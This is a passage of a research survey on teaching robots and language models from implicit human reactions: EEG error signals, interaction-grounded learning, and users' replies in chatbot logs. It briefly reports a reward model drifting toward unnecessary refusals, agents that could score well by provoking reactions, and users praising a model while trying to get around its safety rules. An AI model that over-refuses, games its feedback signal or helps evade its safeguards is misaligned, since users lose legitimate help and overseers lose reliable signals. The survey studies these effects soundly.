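Classifiers of these signals make many mistakes. Suppose a robot errs once in ten actions, and a classifier detects 70% of the errors but raises a false alarm after 30% of the correct actions. In 100 actions, it will raise 7 true alarms and 27 false ones, so about four out of five alarms are wrong.

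The robot can still learn, because it does not have to rely on any single alarm. With feedback of +1 and −1, a correct action receives 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 on average, and a wrong action receives −0.4. If the robot repeats an action 11 times, the majority of the labels will be right about 92% of the time, assuming the mistakes are independent. If any sudden movement sets off the classifier, more repetitions will only strengthen the robot's estimate that fast, correct movements are wrong.

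Experiments reviewed by Poole and Lee fit this account. Xu and colleagues found that brain signals decoded with an average accuracy of 73% helped agents learn faster for most participants. In a simulated navigation task, Akinola and colleagues found that the signals generally helped at accuracies above 65% and did worst near 60%. Wang and colleagues later improved learning at 55% to 60% accuracy by having the agent estimate its own confidence, ask for feedback only when it was unsure, and store the more reliable labels separately. In most of this work, the agent also received some reward from the task itself, so it did not learn from brain signals alone.

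Decoding accuracy also varies from person to person and from hour to hour. The signal depends on the task, its difficulty and how often errors occur, so a decoder trained under one set of conditions can become less accurate when they change. This is a problem for a learning robot, because its errors should become rarer as it trains. Retraining the decoder for each person and session would help, but it takes time, as does fitting and maintaining the electrodes. Observers may produce the brain signal without thinking about it, but they have to wear the equipment, a burden that reading their facial expressions avoids.

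### Replayed brain signals

Kim's master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, approved in December 2025, presents the same experiment as *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025). The experiment used EEG to train a simulated robot arm, and it seems at first to show 12 people teaching a robot through their brain signals. The arm had to pick up a can and carry it to a target without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or a piece of bread. At each step it received a reward of 1 − p from the EEG decoder, combined with a reward for success and a penalty for collisions. Kim compared this with the task reward alone and a hand-written reward for staying close to an ideal path.

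| Reward during training | Success, early | Success, middle | Success, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success and collisions only | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| With decoded EEG | 2% | 17% | 39% |
| With hand-written path reward | 6% | 25% | 54% |

Kim calls the second and third rows comparable, although their final results differ by 15 percentage points. Results varied so much between runs that the difference is hard to interpret.

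In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (November 2025), Kim, Shin and Jang changed the formula to 0.5 − p. An action with a 90% decoded probability of error now earns −0.4 instead of +0.1. They multiplied this value by a weight and added it to the task reward. The success rate was 22% without EEG, 37% at a weight of 0.3 and 14% at 0.5. In Kim's thesis, returns were highest at a weight of 0.7, so a weight that works well in one experiment may work badly in another.

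Nobody watched the arm learn in either experiment. The EEG came from a public dataset of 12 people who had earlier watched a different, real robot. The researchers trained each decoder on recordings from 11 people and fed it the twelfth person's recordings during the arm's training. The thesis describes the data as "replayed" from an offline dataset, but it also describes the method as continuous feedback from a human observer.

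The replayed recordings are of someone watching another robot, so they contain no judgement of what this arm has just done. A program could play recordings of error responses whenever the arm makes a mistake, but then the program's rule for recognising mistakes would supply the judgement, and the EEG would only add realistic noise. If it played the recordings regardless of what the arm did, the feedback would be unrelated to whether a movement was good or bad. Kim and colleagues write that they streamed the recordings in sequence and that the evaluations were aligned in time, but they give no rule for matching recordings to movements. Neither project reports a comparison with shuffled recordings, which would show whether the content of the brain signals made any difference.

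The results therefore offer at most some evidence that a learning algorithm can tolerate noise of this kind, but they do not show that an arm can learn from a person's unintended responses to it. To show that, the observer would have to respond to the agent that is learning. Poole and Lee describe an earlier experiment by Ehrlich and Cheng in which this happened. A person had to guess which of three objects a robot had selected, and the robot used her error signals to learn where to look so that she would guess correctly.

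### Measuring performance through blood flow

Another technique, functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), uses light to track changes in blood flow at the front of the brain. Blood flow responds over seconds, so fNIRS is better suited to detecting judgements about a stretch of behaviour than about a single action. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025) presents fNIRS as a way to make feedback fully implicit, and criticizes some experiments on implicit feedback for asking participants to teach the agent through their reactions.

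A follow-up, *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025), trained models to distinguish several levels of agent performance using brain signals from people who only watched. As a benchmark, it repeated the procedure with people who demonstrated the tasks themselves. On average, participants rated demonstrating as more mentally demanding than watching, which supports the claim that passive feedback takes less effort. The study presents its models as groundwork for training agents with such signals.

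## Working out what reactions mean without labels

Decoders for faces and brain signals need labelled examples. For error-related brain signals, collecting these takes 30 to 40 minutes per person, as Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues note in *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*, and designers often have to repeat the session. The last of the five views of a reaction needs no labels. One person may hum when her robot clears the right glass and another when she is annoyed, so the robot has to learn what the humming means while it learns what the person wants.

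The robot can test guesses about the task without first knowing what the reactions mean, even though learning either seems to require knowing the other. Any guess about the task implies which past actions were right, and therefore what each past reaction must have meant. Most wrong guesses give the same reaction contradictory meanings, so the robot can reject them.

### Testing a goal by the meanings it implies

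Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The observer wants it in cell 1, but the robot knows only that the goal is cell 1, 3 or 5. After each move, she makes one of two sounds, A or B. The table shows four moves and whether each would have been right for each possible goal.

| Move | Sound | If the goal is cell 1 | If the goal is cell 3 | If the goal is cell 5 |
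|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 3 | A | right | right | wrong |
| 3 to 2 | A | right | wrong | wrong |
| 2 to 3 | B | wrong | right | right |
| 3 to 4 | B | wrong | wrong | right |

If the goal were cell 3, each sound would have followed one right move and one wrong move, so neither would have a consistent meaning. Both sounds have a consistent meaning if the goal is cell 1, and for now also if it is cell 5.

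Real signals are less tidy than two sounds. In *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control* (2014), Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues turned each brain response into a list of 34 numbers. Their method, which builds on earlier work with a robot and spoken feedback, runs as follows:

1. For each candidate goal, the agent works out which of its past actions would have been right.
2. It labels the signal that followed each action as "right" or "wrong" accordingly.
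3. It fits a decoder to these labels, in the form of one bell-shaped distribution for the "right" signals and another for the "wrong" ones.
4. It favours the goal whose two distributions overlap least.

The agent measures the overlap on a scale from 0 to 1 and, after every action, multiplies each goal's weight by one minus its overlap. Suppose the overlap stays at 0.2 for the true goal and 0.5 for its only rival. After ten actions, the weights are 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107 and 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001, so the true goal has a probability of 0.99, the level at which the agent made its decision. Each new overlap comes from all the signals so far, so this calculation counts early signals many times and can make the agent too confident.

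*Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*, from the same year, uses a more careful test. For each goal, the agent sets aside each past signal in turn, fits a decoder to the others and checks how well that decoder predicts the missing one. A wrong goal mixes up the labels, so its decoder predicts badly.

Once the agent has settled on a goal, it keeps that goal's labels and uses them to identify the next goal faster. The method requires a finite list of goals that includes the right one, and an observer who reacts in much the same way throughout.

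### One corridor, two readings

In the corridor, an agent that only moves back and forth can never tell which end is the goal. If the goal is on the left and A means good, the observer gives A after every left move and B after every right move. The reactions are the same if the goal is on the right and A means bad. Grizou and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate such mirror images, and suggest adding a stop action that is correct only at the goal.

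It matters where the robot stops:

| Robot's action | Goal left, A means good | Goal right, A means bad |
|---|---|---|
| Moves left | A | A |
| Moves right | B | B |
| Stops at the left end | A | A |
| Stops at the right end | B | B |
| Stops in the middle | B | A |

The agent can find out which reading is correct by stopping in the middle. That is wrong under both readings, so whatever sound follows must mean "bad". If the observer responds with B, the goal is on the left. Stopping at an end doesn't help, because the readings differ both on whether the stop was right and on what the sounds mean, so the observer would make the same sound under either one.

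The robot therefore needs an action that is right under both readings or wrong under both. Grizou and colleagues illustrate this with a T-shaped corridor whose goal is at one end of the crossbar. Moving up the trunk is right for either goal and moving down is wrong, so the robot can learn from these moves what the signals mean, but not which end the person wants. Moves along the crossbar distinguish the two goals but don't show what the signals mean, so the robot has to make both kinds of move to identify the goal.

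Such an agent has to choose some actions for the information they provide. In simulations for the brain-control study, an agent that always pursued the goal it rated most likely never identified a goal within 400 actions. The researchers' agent planned routes to places where the remaining hypotheses predicted different signals.

Prior knowledge about the reactions can also settle which reaction means what. In some brain-controlled spelling systems, only one flash in six should produce the relevant brain response, so a designer can tell the two kinds of signal apart by how often they occur.

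### Tests with brain signals

In the 2014 brain-control experiment, four participants watched an agent move around a grid of 25 cells. They knew the target cell and mentally judged each action as right or wrong. The agent did not know the target and had no earlier recordings of their brain signals. Each person completed five runs of 200 actions, and the agent identified the correct target in all 20 runs. It needed 85 actions on average, which took a little over four minutes, and individual runs ranged from 47 to 157 actions. The usual calibration for such signals takes 300 to 600 examples, during which the person cannot control anything.

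A longer test with eight people was less accurate. Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues (2015), in *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials*, replaced the overlap measure, which had sometimes failed through overconfidence, with a version of the leave-one-out test. Each participant watched 500 actions over about 50 minutes, and the target changed whenever the agent decided it had reached one. Across all eight participants, the agents reached 55 correct targets and 12 wrong ones. The best session had 16 correct and two wrong, and the worst had two correct and two wrong.

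The agent needed 165 actions on average for the first target and about 60 for each later one, as expected if it was reusing what it had learned about the signals. It labelled more than 90% of each participant's signals correctly.

Iturrate and colleagues used the same recordings to simulate an agent with ordinary calibration:

| Average per person, in 500 actions | Learning without labels | Simulated calibration |
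|---|---|---|
| Actions used only for calibration | 0 | 202 |
| Actions until the first target | 165 | 306 |
| Correct targets | 6.88 | 3.97 |
| Wrong targets | 1.50 | 0.10 |

Skipping calibration gave people control sooner, but about 18% of the targets reached were wrong, compared with about 2% in the simulation. Iturrate and colleagues suggest that the early decoder was unstable and that participants may have been confused when the agent moved to gather information instead of approaching the goal. A wrong decision also leaves the agent with false labels, because it treats the labels of its chosen goal as correct from then on. Iturrate and colleagues propose a few minutes of ordinary calibration followed by continuous learning without labels, which seems a sensible compromise for a device such as a prosthetic arm.

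The 2015 agent also had some help interpreting the signals. It had a goal-reached action, which works like the stop in the corridor, and the researchers built in the fact that brain responses to errors have more power on average than responses to correct actions. They also told participants to judge every action and keep the same target until the agent reached it. The experiments therefore show that an agent can learn an unknown code from an attentive judge, which is easier than learning one from someone who reacts only occasionally and may change her mind.

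### Interaction-grounded learning

Listing every possible goal is feasible for 25 cells, but not for everything someone might ask a smart speaker to do. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) replaced the list with knowledge of one way of behaving that is bad.

In each round of their problem, the agent observes a context *x*, such as a spoken request, and chooses an action *a*, such as a reply. The reward *r* is 1 if the person is satisfied and 0 if not. The agent never sees *r*, but it receives a feedback vector *y*, a list of numbers that might describe the person's tone of voice.

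The agent has to learn a policy π and a decoder ψ, which turns each feedback vector into a number between 0 and 1. Let V(π) be the average hidden reward of a policy and V(π, ψ) its average decoded reward. Simply maximising V(π, ψ) would fail, because a decoder that returned 1 for everything would give every policy a perfect score. The agent therefore maximises the difference

V(π, ψ) − V(π_bad, ψ)

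where π_bad is the policy known to be bad, typically choosing at random. A decoder that returns 1 for everything now scores 0. If the feedback depends only on the hidden reward, the difference equals

(V(π) − V(π_bad)) × Δψ

where Δψ is the decoder's average output when the person is satisfied minus its average output when she is not.

Suppose a decoder's output averages 0.8 for satisfied people and 0.3 for dissatisfied ones, so Δψ is 0.5. If the learned policy satisfies people 90% of the time and random choice does so 10% of the time, the decoder's average output is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 higher under the learned policy. A worse decoder, with a smaller but still positive Δψ, would shrink this difference in the same proportion for every policy, so the best policy would still score highest.

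Xie and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The context was an image, the action was a guess at the digit, and the feedback was a picture of a 1 after a correct guess and a 0 after a wrong one. The agent was not told what these pictures meant. After 60,000 random guesses, it recognised 82.2% of digits, compared with 85.6% for an agent that saw the true reward of each guess and 90.6% for one trained on the correct answers. The pictures are a much cleaner signal than a human reaction, so the result shows only that the method can work when its assumptions hold.

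The simpler approach of sorting the feedback into clusters and treating one cluster as approval works for the pictures of 1s and 0s, but Xie and colleagues prove that it fails in general. They describe ten versions of the digit task. In version 3, for example, a correct guess produces a picture of a 3, and a wrong guess produces any other digit with equal probability. If the agent guesses at random, every digit appears 10% of the time in all ten versions, so the agent can't tell from the pictures alone which digit means "correct". It also has to consider which contexts and actions came before each picture.

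### Why both assumptions are needed

The method assumes that feedback depends only on the hidden reward. A satisfied person would then react in the same range of ways regardless of what she asked for or what the agent did. If this assumption fails, the agent can score well by provoking one particular reaction, whether or not it means approval.

Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, give an example. A version of it goes like this: a person thinks of a digit and the agent shows one. If the agent is wrong, the feedback is the digit it showed, and if it is right, the feedback is the next digit up, with 0 following 9. An agent that always shows 1 gets a 1 back nine times out of ten. With a decoder that counts only a 1 as approval, this useless policy scores 0.9 and random choice scores 0.1, a difference of 0.8. A perfect policy receives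 every digit equally often, just as random choice does, so its difference is 0 with any decoder. (The paper's own calculation uses a decoder that counts only a 2 and gets 0.9. This overlooks the fact that showing 1 is usually wrong, but the conclusion still holds.)

The other assumption is that the bad policy is bad enough. The agent could learn to do everything wrong while its decoder treats disapproval as approval. In that case both V(π) − V(π_bad) and Δψ are negative, so their product is positive. The assumption ensures that this upside-down solution scores less than the right one. With a perfect decoder and one right action out of K, the scores are:

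| Actions to choose from | Random choice is right | Score of the right solution | Score of the upside-down solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 |

With two actions, the scores tie, as in the corridor problem. A robot that can only move left or right chooses correctly half the time by chance, so it cannot tell approval from disapproval by which is rarer.

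Under these assumptions, Xie, Langford and colleagues prove a limit on regret, the total reward the agent loses compared with the best available policy. After an initial period of random actions, regret over T rounds grows no faster than roughly T^(2/3), so the bound on the average loss per round halves when there are eight times as many rounds. The initial period has to be longer when the two solutions have similar scores, because with too little data the agent might choose the upside-down one. The proof also assumes that people's reactions keep the same meaning throughout.

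### Reactions that also reveal the action

Many reactions depend on what the agent did as well as on whether it was right. A person may flinch whenever a robot's arm moves fast, even if she wanted that movement. The 2022 method allows for this by learning a separate decoder for each action. Separate decoders succeed in the digit example, but a single decoder for all actions would fail because getting an 8 back means "right" if the agent showed a 7 and "wrong" if it showed an 8.

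For each action, the agent learns one model that predicts from the context whether the action is right and another that decodes the feedback. Training makes the two models agree on real pairs of context and feedback and disagree when the pairs are shuffled. This separates two kinds of reaction but does not show which is approval. The agent therefore uses a baseline policy known to be wrong more than half the time when it chooses that action. If the decoder labels most reactions to the baseline as approval, the agent swaps the decoder's two labels.

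Xie and colleagues compared this method with the 2021 version on 271 classification datasets, where the feedback contained both the agent's answer and whether it was correct. The new method reached an average accuracy of 35.7%. The old one reached 15.7%, less than the 25.3% achieved by always giving the same answer. An agent that saw the true reward reached 58.0%. On the 83 largest datasets, the new method's accuracy rose to 50.1%, against 58.4% for the agent that saw the reward, which suggests that the method needs a lot of data.

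Another simulation involved a person who thinks of a 7, 8 or 9 while a scanner records her brain activity. The feedback mixed her perception of the agent's guess with her judgement of it. The old method stayed at chance, about 33%, while the new one reached 89% with 1% noise and 64% with 10% noise. The simulator drew on real brain scans, but no real person responded to the agent's guesses.

Even the new method requires that the context not affect the reaction directly. Some such restriction is unavoidable, because no algorithm could learn from feedback that only repeated the context and the action, which the agent already knows.

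### Reactions that differ between people

A method that serves many users has to handle people who express the same opinion differently. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2022) lets feedback depend on the context, which can include who the user is. It also points out that a hidden reward with only two values cannot distinguish indifference from dissatisfaction. With such a reward, a recommender system would treat someone who scrolled past a song the same as someone who hated it.

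This method worked in experiments but had no theoretical guarantee. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) provided one in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, but returned to a reward with two values. They assume that, for a given person and context, the action affects the reaction only by affecting whether the person is satisfied. Their agent first acts at random and learns to guess from the context and the reaction which action it had taken.

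Suppose one of five actions is right. A satisfied reaction identifies which action the agent took, because only the right one could have caused it, while a dissatisfied reaction leaves four equally likely actions. A reaction that identifies the action must therefore mean approval, whatever form it takes for this person. If two of four actions were right, either reaction would leave two possibilities and the method would fail. The theory therefore requires that, in every context, the actions' expected rewards add up to less than half the number of actions, and that at least one action is good enough to stand out.

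With limited data, the agent's estimates are imperfect. If its estimated probability for the right action is 0.97 instead of 1, a strict cut-off at 1 would count this as no reward. Zhang and colleagues replace the cut-off with a reward that rises gradually, in the five-action example from 0 at a probability of 0.625 to 1 at a probability of 1. An estimate of 0.97 then counts as a reward of 0.92. With this change, they prove that regret grows no faster than about T^(2/3), as in the original method.

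### One reaction after several steps

All these versions of interaction-grounded learning assume that a reaction follows every action and that no action affects the next situation. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to sequences of actions, such as a conversation in which a language model asks several questions before answering. The agent receives only one reaction, at the end. It first finds out which final situations it can reach reliably. It then tries random actions in those situations and learns to guess the last action from the reaction, as in the 2024 method. This gives it an estimated reward, which it uses to improve the whole sequence.

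The guarantee is weaker for sequences, where regret can grow roughly as fast as T^(3/4). Halving the bound on the average loss then takes 16 times as many conversations instead of eight times as many. Zhang and colleagues report that the method learned personalised objectives in an artificial task and on a dataset of real user bookings.

The designer also has to set some values in advance. If a conversation has gone so badly that every possible reply is equally poor, the agent cannot work out how bad things are by comparing reactions, so the designer has to give that situation a value, such as 0.

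The extension still assumes that, given the context, the final situation and the hidden reward, the reaction doesn't depend on how the agent reached that situation. This assumption is doubtful for real conversations. A user who gets a good answer after six needless questions may reply curtly, and the agent could then mistake her irritation with the questions for dissatisfaction with the answer.

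## Learning from what users say next to a language model

When a user tells a chatbot "I said YES or NO only", the language model already has a usable decoder for this reaction, because it has learned from a great deal of text how people complain, correct and thank one another. It also shares much of the user's context, since both have access to the request, the answer and everything said before. The user's reaction usually follows directly after the answer it concerns. A robot that sees a frown may be unable to tell whether the frown is about the glass, but a chatbot can compare the complaint with the request and find the words it should have left out.

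Researchers usually call such replies implicit feedback, although the user clearly wants to influence the model and get a better answer now. Her reply is explicit feedback within the conversation, but it is implicit as feedback for training because she is probably not thinking about how a later version of the model will behave.

### How often users comment on an answer

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of the messages opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. Another 26.5% retried a request with feedback, about 5% retried one without feedback, and only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were retries with feedback.

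Other counts differ, partly because researchers define feedback differently. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a model sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found 17% negative, 1% positive and 82% neither. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every turn of 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback they had labelled, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

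Praise is rare in all three counts, whereas nearly all of Knox and Stone's trainers, who had agreed to teach, gave more praise than punishment. A satisfied chatbot user can make her next request or leave without saying so, and methods that learn from conversations therefore rely mainly on complaints. *DRIFT*, for example, bases its training on signs of dissatisfaction because explicit satisfaction is scarce.

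### Turning replies into preferences

Many methods for training language models need pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. Jin and colleagues make such pairs from users' replies. If a user writes "Could you provide more details?", the model rewrites its earlier answer with more details, and the rewrite counts as the better answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the model. The training input also includes a persona, a short summary of the user's preferences drawn from earlier conversations.

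Most requests receive no feedback. For each of these, Jin and colleagues have the model write 64 answers. A network called a reward model scores each answer, taking the user's persona into account, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the pair.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, and compared both methods with versions that ignored the reply or the persona. In the first test, another language model, o3, judged whether a particular user would prefer the trained model's answer to ChatGPT's original one. The second test, AlpacaEval 2.0, uses general instructions that aren't tied to a particular user.

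| Training | Wins when judged for the user | Wins on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites that ignore the reply | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites guided by the reply | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Reward model without a persona | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Reward model with a persona | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Most of the improvement over the untrained model did not depend on the reply. Using the reply added 5.7 points when the judge considered the user, but only half a point on general instructions. Ten people who compared answers preferred the model trained on guided rewrites to the untrained one 72.6% of the time, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the replies from the rest of the training.

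The method also needs a filter. Jin and colleagues discard rewrites that the reward model scores below the original, along with other low-quality pairs. Without the filter, the guided rewrites improved the user-based results by 2.5 points instead of 23.4. The method therefore relies heavily on an existing reward model to select which replies to keep.

To avoid training on ChatGPT's answers, Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages and had Llama reconstruct the answers from the surrounding conversation. The training data therefore paired users' reactions with answers they had not seen. If ChatGPT had left out details that Llama's reconstruction included, a user's request for more details would wrongly count against the reconstruction.

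### A reward model built from replies

Peng and colleagues use users' replies to train the reward model. A language model sorts each reply into one of five levels. The researchers discard the neutral level and number the others from 1 to 4: explicit rejection, correction of an error, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. Positive engagement includes relevant follow-up questions, on the assumption that a user who keeps asking about an answer found it useful. This gives 186,000 labeled answers without anyone having to compare two answers.

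The labels have an order but no fixed distances, since the step from rejection to correction need not equal the step from engagement to satisfaction. WildReward therefore learns three probabilities for each answer: that its level is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its score is

R = 1 + P(level > 1) + P(level > 2) + P(level > 3)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the answer scores 2.6, which is the average level the model expects.

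On RM-Bench Hard, which tests whether a reward model judges answers by their facts rather than their style and length, the 8-billion-parameter WildReward chose the better answer 69.7% of the time. The best of eight conventional reward models, some with 70 billion parameters, did so 62.8% of the time. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because real users complain about long answers that are wrong. On RewardBench, a more general test, WildReward scored 86.0% and the best conventional model 95.1%, so WildReward's advantage is limited to certain kinds of judgement. Reward models also did better when the same amount of data came from ten times as many users.

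Users also complain when a model rightly refuses a harmful request. Peng and colleagues had a language model look for such complaints and correct their labels, which changed only 572 labels, about 0.3% of the final dataset. The correction raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy at preferring justified refusals from 28.5% to 90.4%. But it also made the model more likely to favour unnecessary refusals, lowering its accuracy at preferring helpful answers to harmless requests from 97.0% to 72.0%. A small number of mislabelled complaints can therefore have a large effect on a model, which is a risk for any dataset that treats users' displeasure as evidence of a bad response.

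### Scoring an answer in hindsight

A complaint about an answer usually concerns only part of it. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) find that part by using the same model to score the words of its answer with the user's next message included in the input. This requires no separate reward model or new answers.

In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants the answer YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." The user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The method then works as follows:

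1. The model gives the probability of each token in its answer, given the conversation up to that point. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark.
2. The researchers add the user's reply to the prompt, describe it as a future message and tell the model to use it as a guide.
3. The model gives the probability of the same tokens again.
4. Training makes a token more likely if its probability rose and less likely if it fell.

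The size of the adjustment depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

A(token) = log [ P(token | conversation, reply) / P(token | conversation) ]

Each probability also takes into account the tokens that came earlier in the answer. With invented probabilities, the first three tokens might give:

| Token | Without the reply | With the reply | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
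| YES | 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.10 |
| the comma | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 |
| water | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.69 |

The model learns to keep the YES and avoid the comma, so next time it is more likely to stop after one word. Kleine Buening and colleagues call the log-ratio an advantage and use it as COACH uses a trainer's feedback. In COACH the trainer gives one number for an action, while here the model turns one sentence into a separate number for every token.

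The instruction to use the reply as a guide is essential. A model that treated the reply purely as evidence would favour the answers that usually come before such a complaint. "YES, water is wet" is much more likely to come before it than a bare "YES", so the model would reinforce the mistake. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their method maximises the user's hidden reward, apart from a normalising term, but only under idealised assumptions about how users reply and how the model uses the reply. The method can't teach a model that doesn't understand the complaint.

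The main experiment used 14,000 conversations from *WildFeedback*, a dataset of WildChat conversations that contain signs of feedback. Training improved the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on all five main measures. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions exactly, rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. The 4-billion-parameter version gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 but lost 1.2 on difficult prompts, mostly mathematics and code. When the researchers trained the smaller model simply to imitate the dataset's old ChatGPT answers, its AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate fell from 37.9% to 18.9%, so the improvement did not come from copying those answers.

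Older GPT models wrote these answers, so Qwen had to rescore text it had not written. The training signal is therefore approximate, but each user was still replying to the answer they saw.

A user's reply that is unrelated to the model's answer should barely change the probabilities. In one example, a user asked for an email to a colleague and then for the product of 27 and 4, and the log-ratios for the email stayed close to zero. Training on unselected conversations did little harm but helped less than training on selected ones. When the researchers trained the larger model on 14,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations, it gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 0.6 on IFEval but lost 0.6 on difficult prompts.

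### Assigning credit within a long task

An agent that changes a flight booking or repairs a phone connection may exchange many messages with a customer and use several tools before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. Designers often give such an agent a single reward at the end, so a helpful question, a mistake and the recovery from it all get the same credit. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment (FACA), which uses the customer's replies to tell these steps apart.

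FACA divides a conversation into segments, each containing everything the agent does between two customer messages. The next message determines the segment's score:

| What the customer does next | Score |
|---|---|
| Confirms, closes the conversation or gives information the agent asked for | +1 |
| Replies vaguely, or the system cannot interpret the reply | 0 |
| Asks for clarification, challenges a solution or changes the goal | −1 |

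The agent attempts each task several times. FACA compares an attempt's final result with the average for the group and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the results vary. It does the same with the customer's reactions at each turn. The advantage of everything the agent did in a segment is then

A = A_outcome + 0.5 × A_reaction

Suppose two of four attempts succeed, so each success has an outcome advantage of +1. After the third segment, three customers confirm and one objects. The average reaction is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so the objection has a reaction advantage of −1.5 / 0.87 ≈ −1.73. If that attempt still succeeded, its third segment has a total advantage of 1 − 0.5 × 1.73 ≈ 0.13. The third segment of the other successful attempt gets 1.29. The agent still learns mainly from success, but gives little credit to the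 step the customer objected to.

The reactions can also help when every attempt in a group succeeds or every attempt fails, because the results then can't be used to tell which attempt was better. This happened in 39% of groups when training the model with 8 billion parameters and 31% when training the one with 14 billion.

Zhao and colleagues tested FACA on nine sets of customer-service tasks and compared it with the same training based only on final results. They trained three agents with each method at each model size. FACA raised the average success rate from 34.7% to 40.6% at 8 billion parameters and from 42.5% to 52.7% at 14 billion.

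Most of the gain came from the two Telecom sets, even though neither was part of the reinforcement learning:

| Success rate | 8 billion, results only | 8 billion, FACA | 14 billion, results only | 14 billion, FACA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Telecom set | 30.7% | 41.2% | 26.3% | 83.6% |
| Second Telecom set | 29.8% | 53.5% | 50.6% | 82.7% |

Averaged over the other seven sets, FACA gained about 2.7 points at the smaller size and only 0.4 at the larger. Zhao and colleagues suggest that replies are more informative in Telecom because the customer does some of the steps on her own device and reports what happened. In the other tasks, much of the progress happens inside the agent's tools, where the customer can't see it.

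Further runs tested whether the content and timing of the reactions mattered. Each figure comes from a single 8-billion-parameter agent:

| Reactions used in training | Average success | Telecom success |
|---|---|---|
| None, final result only | 34.7% | 30.3% |
| Matched to the right segment | 39.4% | 47.4% |
| Shifted by one segment | 33.9% | 29.4% |
| Randomised | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Reversed, so that approval counts against the agent | 15.1% | 17.1% |

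Shifting the reactions by one turn or randomising them removed the whole gain, so the gain did not come merely from the variety that the extra scores added to the training. The experiments with replayed brain signals lacked this kind of comparison.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, played all the customers. With each message it also produced a private label for what the customer was doing, such as "confirm" or "challenge-solution". The agent saw only the message, while FACA took its scores from the label. The experiment therefore shows what an agent can gain when its designer knows the purpose of every reply. Real customers don't label their replies, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether a decoder could recover the purpose from the messages alone.

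### Evidence that the feedback is noisy

Liu and colleagues found feedback in most of the conversations they labelled, but their results from training models on it were much less encouraging. They took answers that users had complained about and had GPT-4o-mini write replacements. In one version they gave it only the original request, and in the other they also gave it the old answer and the complaint. They trained two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the replacements. They tested the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, and on 500 longer and more complex requests from WildBench.

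| Training on WildChat conversations | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Replacements written without the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Replacements written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

The complaints improved results on the short questions but worsened them on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that users in WildBench already state clearly what they want, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow their requests less closely.

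The quality of the original requests also matters. The second source of conversations, LMSYS, comes from a site where people try out and compare models. Liu and colleagues scored its requests for qualities such as specificity and complexity. Randomly chosen requests averaged 0.31, those that led to complaints 0.23, and those that led to praise 0.18. A complaint may therefore follow a vague request that no model could have answered well. Many of the praised answers went to users who were trying to get around a model's safety rules and encouraged it to continue. In WildChat, where people mostly brought everyday tasks, the requests that led to complaints were not worse.

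These results are closer to those of Jin and colleagues than the two studies' opposite conclusions suggest. In both studies, most of the improvement came from writing better answers, whether or not the writer saw the feedback. Jin and colleagues found a clear additional benefit from seeing the feedback only when the judging took into account what the particular user wanted, and they had already removed the rewrites that a reward model scored as worse.

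### Can the judges recognise a correction?

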